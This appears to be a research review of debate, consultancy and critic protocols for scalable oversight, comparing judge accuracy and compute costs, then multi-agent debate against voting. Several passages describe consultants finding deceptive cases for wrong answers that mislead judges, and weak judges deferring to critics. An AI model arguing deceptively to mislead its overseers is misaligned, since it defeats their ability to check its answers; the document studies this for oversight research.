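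The 54% for consultancy is probably lower than the accuracy it could reach with less computation. The consultants also drafted each speech sixteen times, and the judge became less accurate as the number of drafts went up. With one draft per speech, they would have used far fewer calls and misled the judge less often.

Much of the help judges got from these debates came from quotations. Model judges did better when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue, and did worst when debaters could only argue. In two thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Part of the benefit of debate is therefore retrieval, and a model that only picked out passages for and against each answer might provide that part while generating much less text.

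Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern on three tasks in which a text was hidden from the judge, one of them using the same collection of stories. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated and four different models judged. Three of the judges did better after a debate than after consultancy or when answering alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better after a debate than alone. All four did best when they could read the text themselves.

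### A judge who can see everything

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates without hidden evidence, on five text tasks covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, science and school mathematics. The debaters were again copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
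| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the two middle rows, because Gemma may be too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate brought a small benefit or none. Even the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence, since with four judges a p-value that low would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. A ninth task, with questions about images, showed no significant difference either. One explanation they offer is that developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, so training them to judge might change the result.

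Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 claims about technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each debate had three rounds, with speeches of up to 100 words. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate.

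| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The human judges who heard a debate gained 16 percentage points in accuracy, whereas a separate group who heard a consultancy ended about where they began (51% before, 49% after). The gain is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The judges gave 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, so their final accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. They also started below 50%, so changing their minds at random would have moved their accuracy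 up towards it.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly after debate, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, dropped to the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate, which could be chance, though its accuracy fell by about as much after a consultancy. Two other small open-weight models lost accuracy, but not significantly. Gemma 7B's results in Kenton and colleagues also suggest that a very cheap judge can do worse after a debate than if it had ignored the debaters. The larger models were already right on 85% to 93% of the questions, so debate had little room to help.

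Because assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate. The strong model chose the right answer for 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether or not it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

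On the tasks with a hidden text, open consultancy led to higher overall accuracy than open debate, even though it runs only one arguing model. This is because the model was usually right. If it is right 88% of the time, each point of accuracy the judge loses on its right answers cancels about seven points gained on its wrong ones. A user who thinks accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one might still prefer to run the second debater.

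In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of oversight. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore score above 90% while providing no oversight.

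Their alternative measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. Suppose the judge gives a true answer a probability of 80% after hearing a model defend it, and gives a false answer 60% after hearing a model defend that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 100%. The advantage of honesty is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. For their published results they used squared errors instead of logarithms, which gives scores between −2 and 2. GPT-4o mini judged 100 mathematics problems, and several stronger models, some with a calculator, argued for the answers.

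| Method | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

With the judge alone, the model gets a higher reward for agreeing with what the judge already believes. Debate scored highest, but only modestly above the judge alone. For simultaneous debates, the scores correspond to a rise in the judge's average probability for the right answer from 81% to about 85%.

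Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, although it involves more calls. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions makes the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, but didn't tell the models making a single argument this.

### What extra drafts, rounds and verdicts buy

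The next table shows how each kind of extra spending affected accuracy and what it would cost in the debate about the captain, at the prices used earlier.

| Extra spending | Effect on the judge's accuracy | Cost of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Four drafts per speech instead of one (Kenton and colleagues) | No significant change | From 26 to 54 cents |
| Three rounds instead of one (Kenton and colleagues) | No significant change | From 8 to 26 cents |
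| A second debate with the answers in reverse order (Kenton and colleagues) | No significant change | From 26 to 52 cents |
| Questions from the judge after each round (Khan and colleagues) | No change for people, lower for models | Hardly any more money, but more waiting |
| Three verdicts instead of one (Khan and colleagues) | Up 4 points | From 28 to 31 cents, with Opus as judge |

Dropping all three of the extras that Kenton and colleagues tested would cut a debate from 62 calls to three, and its price from more than a dollar to about 8 cents, or 2.2 times the price of a direct answer from Opus. However, they changed one setting at a time, so they did not test dropping all three together, and a difference can be real without being statistically significant.

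Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by how often they persuaded a model judge, and found that more persuasive debaters led the judge to more accurate verdicts. Drawing more drafts made debaters more persuasive, up to about sixteen. Splitting sixteen calls between drafts, critiques and rewrites worked less well than using them all for drafts. The choice of debating model affected persuasiveness more than drafting did. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, drawing four drafts also made debaters more persuasive, but it did not make the judge noticeably more accurate.

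The benefit of drafting also depends on who selects the drafts. It was smaller when a model other than the judge picked them, so some of it seems to come from tailoring speeches to one particular judge. With human judges there is little sign of a benefit. In a series of trials with GPT-4 models as debaters, people gave 86% to 92% correct verdicts, and these trials included debates with a single draft per speech as well as debates with sixteen. (The trials used different questions and instructions, so this is only a rough comparison.)

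In consultancy, extra drafts made the judge's verdicts worse. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for right answers, so further drafts mainly help a consultant find a deceptive case for a wrong one. In debate, an opponent can argue against such a case.

Extra rounds have shown no benefit in debate. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5 judged significantly worse after the second round. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no clear difference between two turns and four. Consultancy, however, improved with more rounds, perhaps because asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

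These results don't rule out the possibility that longer debates help on harder problems. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that, in theory, extra turns matter for problems much more complex than school arithmetic. People may also use rounds differently from models. When Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their human judges, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

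Human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, and model judges did worse when a model asked the questions, even though questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever still seems doubtful. An interactive debate therefore takes longer without producing better verdicts, at least on these stories.

Of the extras in the table, only additional verdicts on a finished debate raised accuracy, and they cost very little. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo removed about a fifth of its errors. Using more than three did not help further, and voting did not improve accuracy in consultancy. Pooling up to six human verdicts per question, weighted by confidence, helped more, raising accuracy after a debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each human verdict cost about $5.40, so six cost about $32.

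A cheaper way to use human judges is to act only on the verdicts they feel sure of. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with a stated confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues also found that accuracy rose at the same cutoff, from 61% to 74%. This takes no extra calls, but someone has to find another way to settle the discarded questions.

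Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining judges. When they grouped people's verdicts and took a vote, 43% of the group decisions were right before the debate and 63% after it. Letting groups talk for three to ten minutes after the debate took more human time but did not improve accuracy (63% before the discussion, 62% after). Panels of seven model judges did no better than panels of three.

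The model panels were an artificial test, because the experimenters instructed about half of the judges to believe something false about the topic. Most of the panels also consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When the seven judges were different models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Discussion lowered accuracy slightly when the judges were all copies of one model, though that drop could be due to chance. Someone paying for several judges would probably do better to choose different models than to add more copies of the same one.

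### A critic for a weak judge

In the proposer-critic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic's job was to help the judge check material it could already see. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule from examples and use it to produce a grid of coloured squares. A programming answer was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer was correct if it matched the right grid exactly.

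They compared four ways of informing the same judge:

1. The judge sees only the proposed answer.
2. In open consultancy, the judge also reads two speeches in which the proposer defends the answer.
3. A critic reads the answer and says whether it agrees, and the judge sees the answer and the criticism.
4. In full debate, proposer and critic then argue for two rounds before the judge decides.

The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 74% of the answers were right, a judge that accepted everything would be right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.43. The table gives gains in points, where 1 point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The fourth column compares full debate with open consultancy, and the last compares the critic's first statement with the answer alone.

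| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from full debate | Gain from one criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to three to five points in the last two rows, but probably not one as large as those in the first three. Because the baseline is open consultancy, the experiment is a harder test for debate than most of the earlier comparisons.

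Part of the gain in the first row came from the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example of its own. Removing these instructions and two other passages raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774 but hardly changed the debate score, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 as the more reliable estimate. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format, and debate still brought no gain with that judge. A comparison of protocols can therefore depend on how well the prompt suits a particular judge.

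#### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings by two requirements. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

Debate doesn't always help when the strong model is better at checking answers than at producing them. The strong model had this advantage in all five pairings, but debate made no difference in two of them. In those two, the critic was about as good at checking as the judge was alone, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

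Elasky and colleagues reviewed the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether judges had checked the arguments. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges made their own check in at least 78% of the cases reviewed, whatever they had been shown. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate also fell when there was a critic. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking for themselves.

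The two parts of the condition held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the data can't show whether one matters more. The data also can't separate the condition from general ability, since debate helped the most capable pairs. Elasky and colleagues therefore present the condition as a hypothesis. It does suggest that, before using a critic on every question, one could run an inexpensive test of whether the critic is better than the judge at classifying some answers already known to be right or wrong.

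In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. A user who trusted the critic could therefore take its opinion without using a judge and lose little accuracy. The judge is there in case the critic is dishonest, but these experiments don't test this because nobody instructed the critics to mislead.

The critic improved verdicts differently depending on the judge. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, a single criticism lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 35 percentage points and raised the acceptance of right ones by 2. Such a change raises the accuracy ceiling for best-of-n. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right answers, and the critic raised its acceptance of them by 33 points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong ones by 9.

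#### Rebuttals

The two rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made almost no difference. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For Qwen3.5-122B with the 35B judge, macro-F1 was 0.846 after one criticism and 0.833 after the full debate, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

A full debate of this kind takes seven calls: an answer, a criticism, four speeches and a verdict. Leaving out the speeches reduces it to three. Open consultancy takes four, since the proposer writes an answer and two speeches before the judge decides. The single criticism thus uses one call fewer than the consultancy, yet scored 0.846 against 0.692. If the calls are of similar length, extra compute can't explain that gain. (The results concern verdicts at inference time, and rebuttals might still be useful in training.)

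#### When the answer key is wrong

How useful a critic appears also depends on the accuracy of the answer key. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's acceptance of wrong programs from 30%, when the judge saw only the answer, to 90%. When Elasky and colleagues examined the benchmark, they found problems in 57% of its tasks, such as ambiguous instructions and tests that rejected valid programs.

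In one task, the instructions were to list a series of dates, including both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so the judge's decision was scored as wrong. A researcher who didn't read the transcripts might conclude that the debate had misled the judge.

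### Using the same compute without a critic

Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant to test whether extra compute of any kind would have the same effect as a critic. Each consultant wrote and defended an answer without seeing the other's work. This takes six calls before the judge decides, the same number as a full debate.

| Code tasks | One consultant | Two consultants | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
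| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | 0.003 |

In the first pairing, the second consultant did not significantly improve the score, which remained well below the 0.833 for debate. In the second pairing, it made the judge worse, but that result is weak evidence about the value of a critic because debate hadn't helped there either. The control therefore covers only one of the three pairings in which debate did help. Elasky and colleagues left the puzzles for later work.

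The scoring also limits what we can conclude from the control. The judge ruled on each consultant's answer separately, and the score counts each ruling. If one program was right and the other wrong, judging both correctly raised the score, but having produced a working program added nothing to it. With best-of-n, the judge would choose between the programs, and the score would be how often the chosen one passed the tests. The second answer could then have helped, particularly if the two programs failed on different problems.

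The extra compute can also be used to run a larger judge. For the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself.

| What the judge sees | Judge: Qwen3.5-35B | Judge: Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one criticism | 0.846 | 0.847 |
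| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Using the larger judge raised the score by 14 points when the judge saw only the answer, but by almost nothing when there was a critic. It also reduced full debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, that advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant. A better judge could therefore provide much of the benefit that debate gave the small judge, without a debate.

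The table also allows a comparison that Elasky and colleagues didn't test. Suppose a user can make only one call to the large model to check an answer. If the large model judges the answer directly, the score is 0.801. If it acts as critic and the small model gives the verdict, the score is 0.846, but this also requires a call to the small model. With the simpler instructions, the scores are 0.788 and 0.847. Using the large model as critic rather than judge therefore appears to raise the score by about five points.

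The most likely explanation is the difference in instructions, since the critic and the large judge are the same model looking at the same answer. The small judge scores close to the critic, so the critic's prompt probably gets better judgements from the large model than the judge's prompt does. If so, a single call to the large model with the critic's prompt could be about as accurate without the small judge. Testing this directly would require having the large model judge alone with the critic's instructions.

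None of the main comparisons in these five studies tests best-of-n against an oversight debate that uses the same number of tokens. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues use best-of-n only to improve the speeches within a debate. The programming tasks would suit such a test. The strong model could write several programs with the tokens that one program and a criticism would take, and the same small judge could pick one. The hidden tests would then show whether the extra programs or the criticism led to more working code.

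## Equal-compute experiments in which models vote or converge

Most equal-compute tests compare multi-agent debate with a vote among independent answers generated with similar compute. Neither method uses a weaker judge. Voting is a fair baseline here because nobody suspects the model of lying.

These tests show how models react to arguments written by other models. That is relevant to oversight because a judge also reads arguments and may change its mind for better or worse. The tests can't directly show whether a judge would catch a stronger model's mistakes.

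### A vote that comes free with the debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote among the copies' first answers, which needs no model calls beyond those answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recomputed the averages over the study's 14 model-benchmark pairs and found that a single run was right 67.0% of the time, the vote 74.7% and the debate 71.5%.

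Voting alone adds 7.6 points to the score of a single run, and the exchange of answers then takes away 3.1, leaving debate 4.5 points above a single run. Debate used more compute than voting but failed to beat it on eight of the 14 pairs. It scored higher on the other six, possibly because of the extra compute.

According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Choi and colleagues explain this pattern by treating debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In their model, each round moves some agents towards the right answer and others away from it, and these movements cancel out on average.

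Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of when a round of discussion helps. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, that share changes by (1 − p)a − pb. The share rises if p is below a/(a + b) and falls if p is above it.

Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer (a), and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one (b). The threshold above which discussion lowers accuracy is then 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 78%, so the same kind of discussion can help a weak group and harm a strong one. The model simplifies by assuming that an agent's chance of switching doesn't depend on how many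 peers are right, when agents often follow the majority.

### Nine turns against nine samples

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* covers 23 open-weight models from eleven developers, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In each debate, three copies of a model each produced one output per round for three rounds, for a total of nine. The baseline was a vote among nine independent outputs from the same model. Each task had 100 questions.

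| Average accuracy | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. It had no advantage over a vote among nine samples. The only significant difference between those two methods was on CSQA, where the vote did better.

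Debate and voting generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the debaters also read one another's answers. Debate also took 1.6 times as long. With as many total tokens as debate used, the voting method could have drawn about 30 samples instead of nine.

Discussion raised accuracy in ten teams of mixed models, from 84.6% after the independent first answers to 87.2% after one exchange. Accuracy then stayed flat up to the fifth round. Across the transcripts, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A user who already has three first answers may therefore gain from one exchange, but in this study could have gained about as much from more samples.

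The comparison also depended on the serving software's limit on how many tokens a model can handle at once. When a long debate exceeds this limit, the software may cut text without reporting an error. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before the researchers corrected for this, and the two were level afterwards. Older studies that don't report such cuts may therefore make debate look worse than it is.

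*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate with self-correction. Teams of ten copies of a model worked for three rounds on hard arithmetic and science questions. In the debates, each copy read the reasoning and answers of the other nine before revising its own answer. In the self-correction teams, each copy got the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer.

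With equal numbers of copies and rounds, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, up to 28,631 per problem, and was no more accurate in any configuration. Most of the extra tokens come from copies reading their peers' reasoning. If each peer's reasoning takes up to 140 tokens, ten copies that each read nine peers in each of two rounds can read 25,200 tokens in total.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways the debates failed. Agents adopted the majority answer in up to 85.5% of cases, whether or not it was right. Peers' reasoning also led agents to abandon correct answers. The vote sometimes discarded a right answer that at least one team member had given, which lowered accuracy by up to 32.3 points. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two peers.

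All three models in that study have seven or eight billion parameters, and two of them answered only 100 questions per benchmark, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. The comparison also doesn't show how a debate with assigned roles would perform, since no model in these teams was assigned to object.

### When reading leaves less room to reason

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study a different way in which debate can lose. They assume that each agent has a fixed window of tokens for everything it reads and writes. Every message from a peer then leaves the agent less room to reason. Their model predicts the best number of agents in five steps:

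1. Subtract from the window W the question (q tokens), a fixed overhead (c) and the messages of the other n − 1 agents (m tokens each). The room left for reasoning is g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m.
2. Work out how often one agent is right with that much room. This probability is β = P·gᵏ/(gᵏ + g₀ᵏ), where P is the agent's accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which it reaches half of P, and k sets how sharply accuracy rises around that point.
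3. Subtract the probability of the most common wrong answer. If a share w of all wrong answers is the same one, the margin is δ = β − w(1 − β). A vote amplifies this margin, so more votes help only while it is positive.
4. Allow for agents that make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two agents is ρ, then n agents count as n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent votes.
5. Multiply the margin by the square root of the number of independent votes, and choose the n that gives the highest score.

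Nguyen and colleagues measured these quantities for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K. A question takes 128 tokens, the overhead takes 64 and each message takes 320. Accuracy with ample room is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens, k is 6.9, the correlation is 0.36 and w is about 0.4. The table applies the five steps to a window of 2,000 tokens.

| Agents | Room to reason (tokens) | Accuracy of each agent | Independent votes | Score |
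|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 1.74 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 2.05 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | 2.14 | −0.24 |

Five agents are best. A sixth leaves each agent only 208 tokens, too few for most solutions, and accuracy falls sharply. With a window of 1,200 tokens, the same calculation gives two as the best number of agents. With 4,500 tokens, even eight agents have enough tokens each, and the correlation between their votes becomes the main limit. Any number of agents counts as at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8, independent votes.

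Samples that don't read one another keep all 1,808 tokens for reasoning, so five of them score 1.18, almost the same as five debaters. Eight samples score 1.24, while eight debaters have no tokens left for reasoning. Debate wins only if reading peers raises the accuracy an agent can reach by more than the loss of reasoning tokens lowers it. A gain of 0.6 points is enough with five agents and 2,000 tokens, but three agents with 1,200 tokens need a gain of about seven points.

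Nguyen and colleagues also measured that gain directly, by letting agents with ample room read one peer's output. On two benchmarks, Falcon3-7B improved by 2.3 and 4.1 points, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size, lost 2.0 and 3.8.

The experiments testing the theory covered five small models on four tasks, with seven window sizes and groups of two to eight agents, for a total of 980 settings. A vote among independent samples matched or beat debate in 93% of them. The vote was significantly better in 57% of settings and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest.

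The experiment held the window and the number of agents equal, and debaters answered twice while sampled agents answered once, so lack of compute can't explain debate's losses. The 93% figure makes debate look worse than it would in sensible use, because it counts ties and includes settings that the table above shows are poor choices, such as eight agents sharing a very small window. Averaged over all settings, the vote was right 69.3% of the time and debate 55.0%. At debate's best group size, the figures were 69.4% and 67.8%.

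The gap also shrank as the window grew. It averaged 42 points at 1,200 tokens, partly because many of the larger groups had almost no room to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it was below one point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within the noise up to 32,000 tokens.

The gap would probably be small in a debate about the captain's story. A debater's longest prompt there is about 8,000 tokens, and even Anthropic's small model has a price for prompts above 100,000 tokens. For such models, a longer prompt mainly adds expense, although models that reason for thousands of tokens need larger context windows than the ones tested here.

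### Equal reasoning, equal steps and equal limits

Tran and Kiela (2026) also gave a debate and a single model the same number of reasoning tokens in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, which tests questions that require combining several facts. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, the single model did at least as well in 64 of 96 comparisons.

The average difference, however, was only 0.7 points. In half of the comparisons, the "multi-agent" system was one model refining its own work in a single context. Without those comparisons, the average shifts to 0.2 points in favour of several agents. The two approaches were therefore about equally accurate when they used the same amount of reasoning.

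Nguyen and colleagues got a different result when they compared debate with one long chain of reasoning. Debate led by 0.2 to 9.9 points. The single model was allowed 8,192 tokens but stopped after roughly 275 on GSM8K and 540 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A vote among independent samples gave the same advantage over the single chain as debate did. For models that can't make use of longer reasoning, several attempts are a better use of compute than one long one, whether or not the attempts draw on each other.

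*Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single tool-using agents with teams of them, giving both the same maximum number of steps. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the benefit of a team faded once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. In the 18 comparisons he extracted, all on programming and command-line tasks, teams scored 4.2 points lower than single agents on average, but scored higher in five.

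A cutoff near 45% fits the idea that discussion helps weak groups and harms strong ones, but the cutoff isn't fixed. In the model with switching probabilities, it depends on how often discussion corrects an agent and how often it misleads one, and both rates can change with the task and the language model.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. One model could use them for a single answer, for three answers and a vote, or for a debate in which two agents criticised each other and a moderator decided. MuSiQue in the table is a set of multi-hop questions.

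| | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate came first only for Llama on MuSiQue, and that lead could come from generating more tokens. Debate and voting had the same token limit, but the median debate on MuSiQue generated between 422 and 518 tokens, depending on the model, and the median vote between 26 and 117. Ministral's vote probably scored low on GSM8K because of a poor sampling setting, since some samples contained garbled arithmetic.

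The questions on which the methods gave different answers are more interesting for oversight than the averages. For Llama on MuSiQue, three samples gave the same answer on 127 questions. Debate changed 17 of those answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Debate can therefore correct shared errors that voting can't detect, but in this experiment it introduced about as many errors as it fixed. When all three samples gave different answers, debate corrected the vote on 16 questions and made it wrong on only two.

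(Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi state that 66% of the questions on which debate helped had unanimous votes. Their own counts give 36% for Llama, and reach 66% only when two-to-one votes are included.)

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine published studies, including those by Choi et al., Tran et al. and Kim et al. Five of the nine compare multi-agent systems with both a baseline that draws several samples and a single greedy run, in which a model always picks the most likely next token. Across the 318 comparisons in these five studies, the multi-agent system beat the greedy run in 123, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline.

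The other 70 systems kept their lead, though the baseline often used fewer tokens. Most of the 53 systems that lost their lead had also started with a small one, and only 15 of them had beaten the single run by more than chance would easily explain.

Across eight studies with sampled or resource-matched baselines, multi-agent systems trailed the baselines by 4.2 points on average, and their average was lower in every study. One study supplies a large share of the data, and without it the deficit falls to 2.9 points. Multi-agent systems also trailed a single greedy run by 3.2 points, but the same study supplies half of those comparisons. In the other half, they trailed by only about half a point on average.

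The audit doesn't show how often multi-agent systems help in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies by hand and six of the nine set out to question such systems. Researchers who introduce a method may instead favor it. For example, one method from Ke and colleagues led by 8.9 points in its original tests but trailed by 2.4 in a later audit. The range of results Sajjadi Mohammadabadi predicts for a new study includes both losses and gains.

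#### A controlled experiment

In his own comparison, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. They reached 56.7% accuracy using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent samples reached 58.1% using 13,982. The 1.4-point difference has a margin of error of about five points either way, so debate may have been slightly better or clearly worse than voting, but it is unlikely to have been more than 3.5 points better.

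Voting on the five initial answers instead of continuing the debate would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

He then replaced each peer's message with text about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's character count. Debates with these irrelevant messages reached 55.0%, only 1.7 points below real ones. Much of what looks like persuasion may therefore come from answering the question again. But real discussion did create agreement. All five debaters ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

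A second task was meant to favour discussion by dividing the evidence among five agents. Each agent saw four facts that pointed to a wrong candidate and two of the six that pointed to the right one. The agents could see that the right candidate was better only if they pooled their facts.

| Method | Right candidate chosen |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random guess among four candidates | 25.0% |
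| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% |
| Debate with divided facts | 18.2% |
| Vote of five, with divided facts | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30, with divided facts | 1.0% |

Debate beat voting, including a vote of 30 that used almost as many tokens, but it did worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all the facts that only it could contribute in just 6% of cases, so the group seldom had the evidence it needed. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, 94% of the text was private thinking that the other agents could not read. The model's accuracy fell from 100% when it had all the facts to 0% when the facts were divided among agents.

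These results come mainly from one small model and an artificial task, but they show that dividing the evidence isn't enough to make discussion worthwhile. The participants also have to bring up the relevant facts and use them.

### Evidence in favour of discussion

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. It is the only study in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit in which multi-agent systems lead on average, by 2.0 points, at comparable compute. Nguyen and colleagues point to a difference in set-up that may explain the disagreement. In the 2026 study, each agent had its own context, so reading a peer's output didn't reduce the space it had for its own reasoning.

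According to the token-window model, separate contexts remove debate's handicap but don't give it an advantage. If debate still wins, agents must be gaining something from what they read, as Falcon3-7B did in the test with one peer. The evidence for this is thin, because the audit contains only two configurations from the study. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took both from published plots of accuracy against compute, without a match for each question, and classes them as undetermined.

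Another argument for discussion is that most experiments test it with copies of one model, which tend to share mistakes and so have little chance to correct one another. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* and recommend combining different models. If the correlation is 0.5 between copies and 0.3 between different models, four copies of one model count as 1.6 independent votes under the formula of Nguyen and colleagues, while two copies each of two models count as 1.9.

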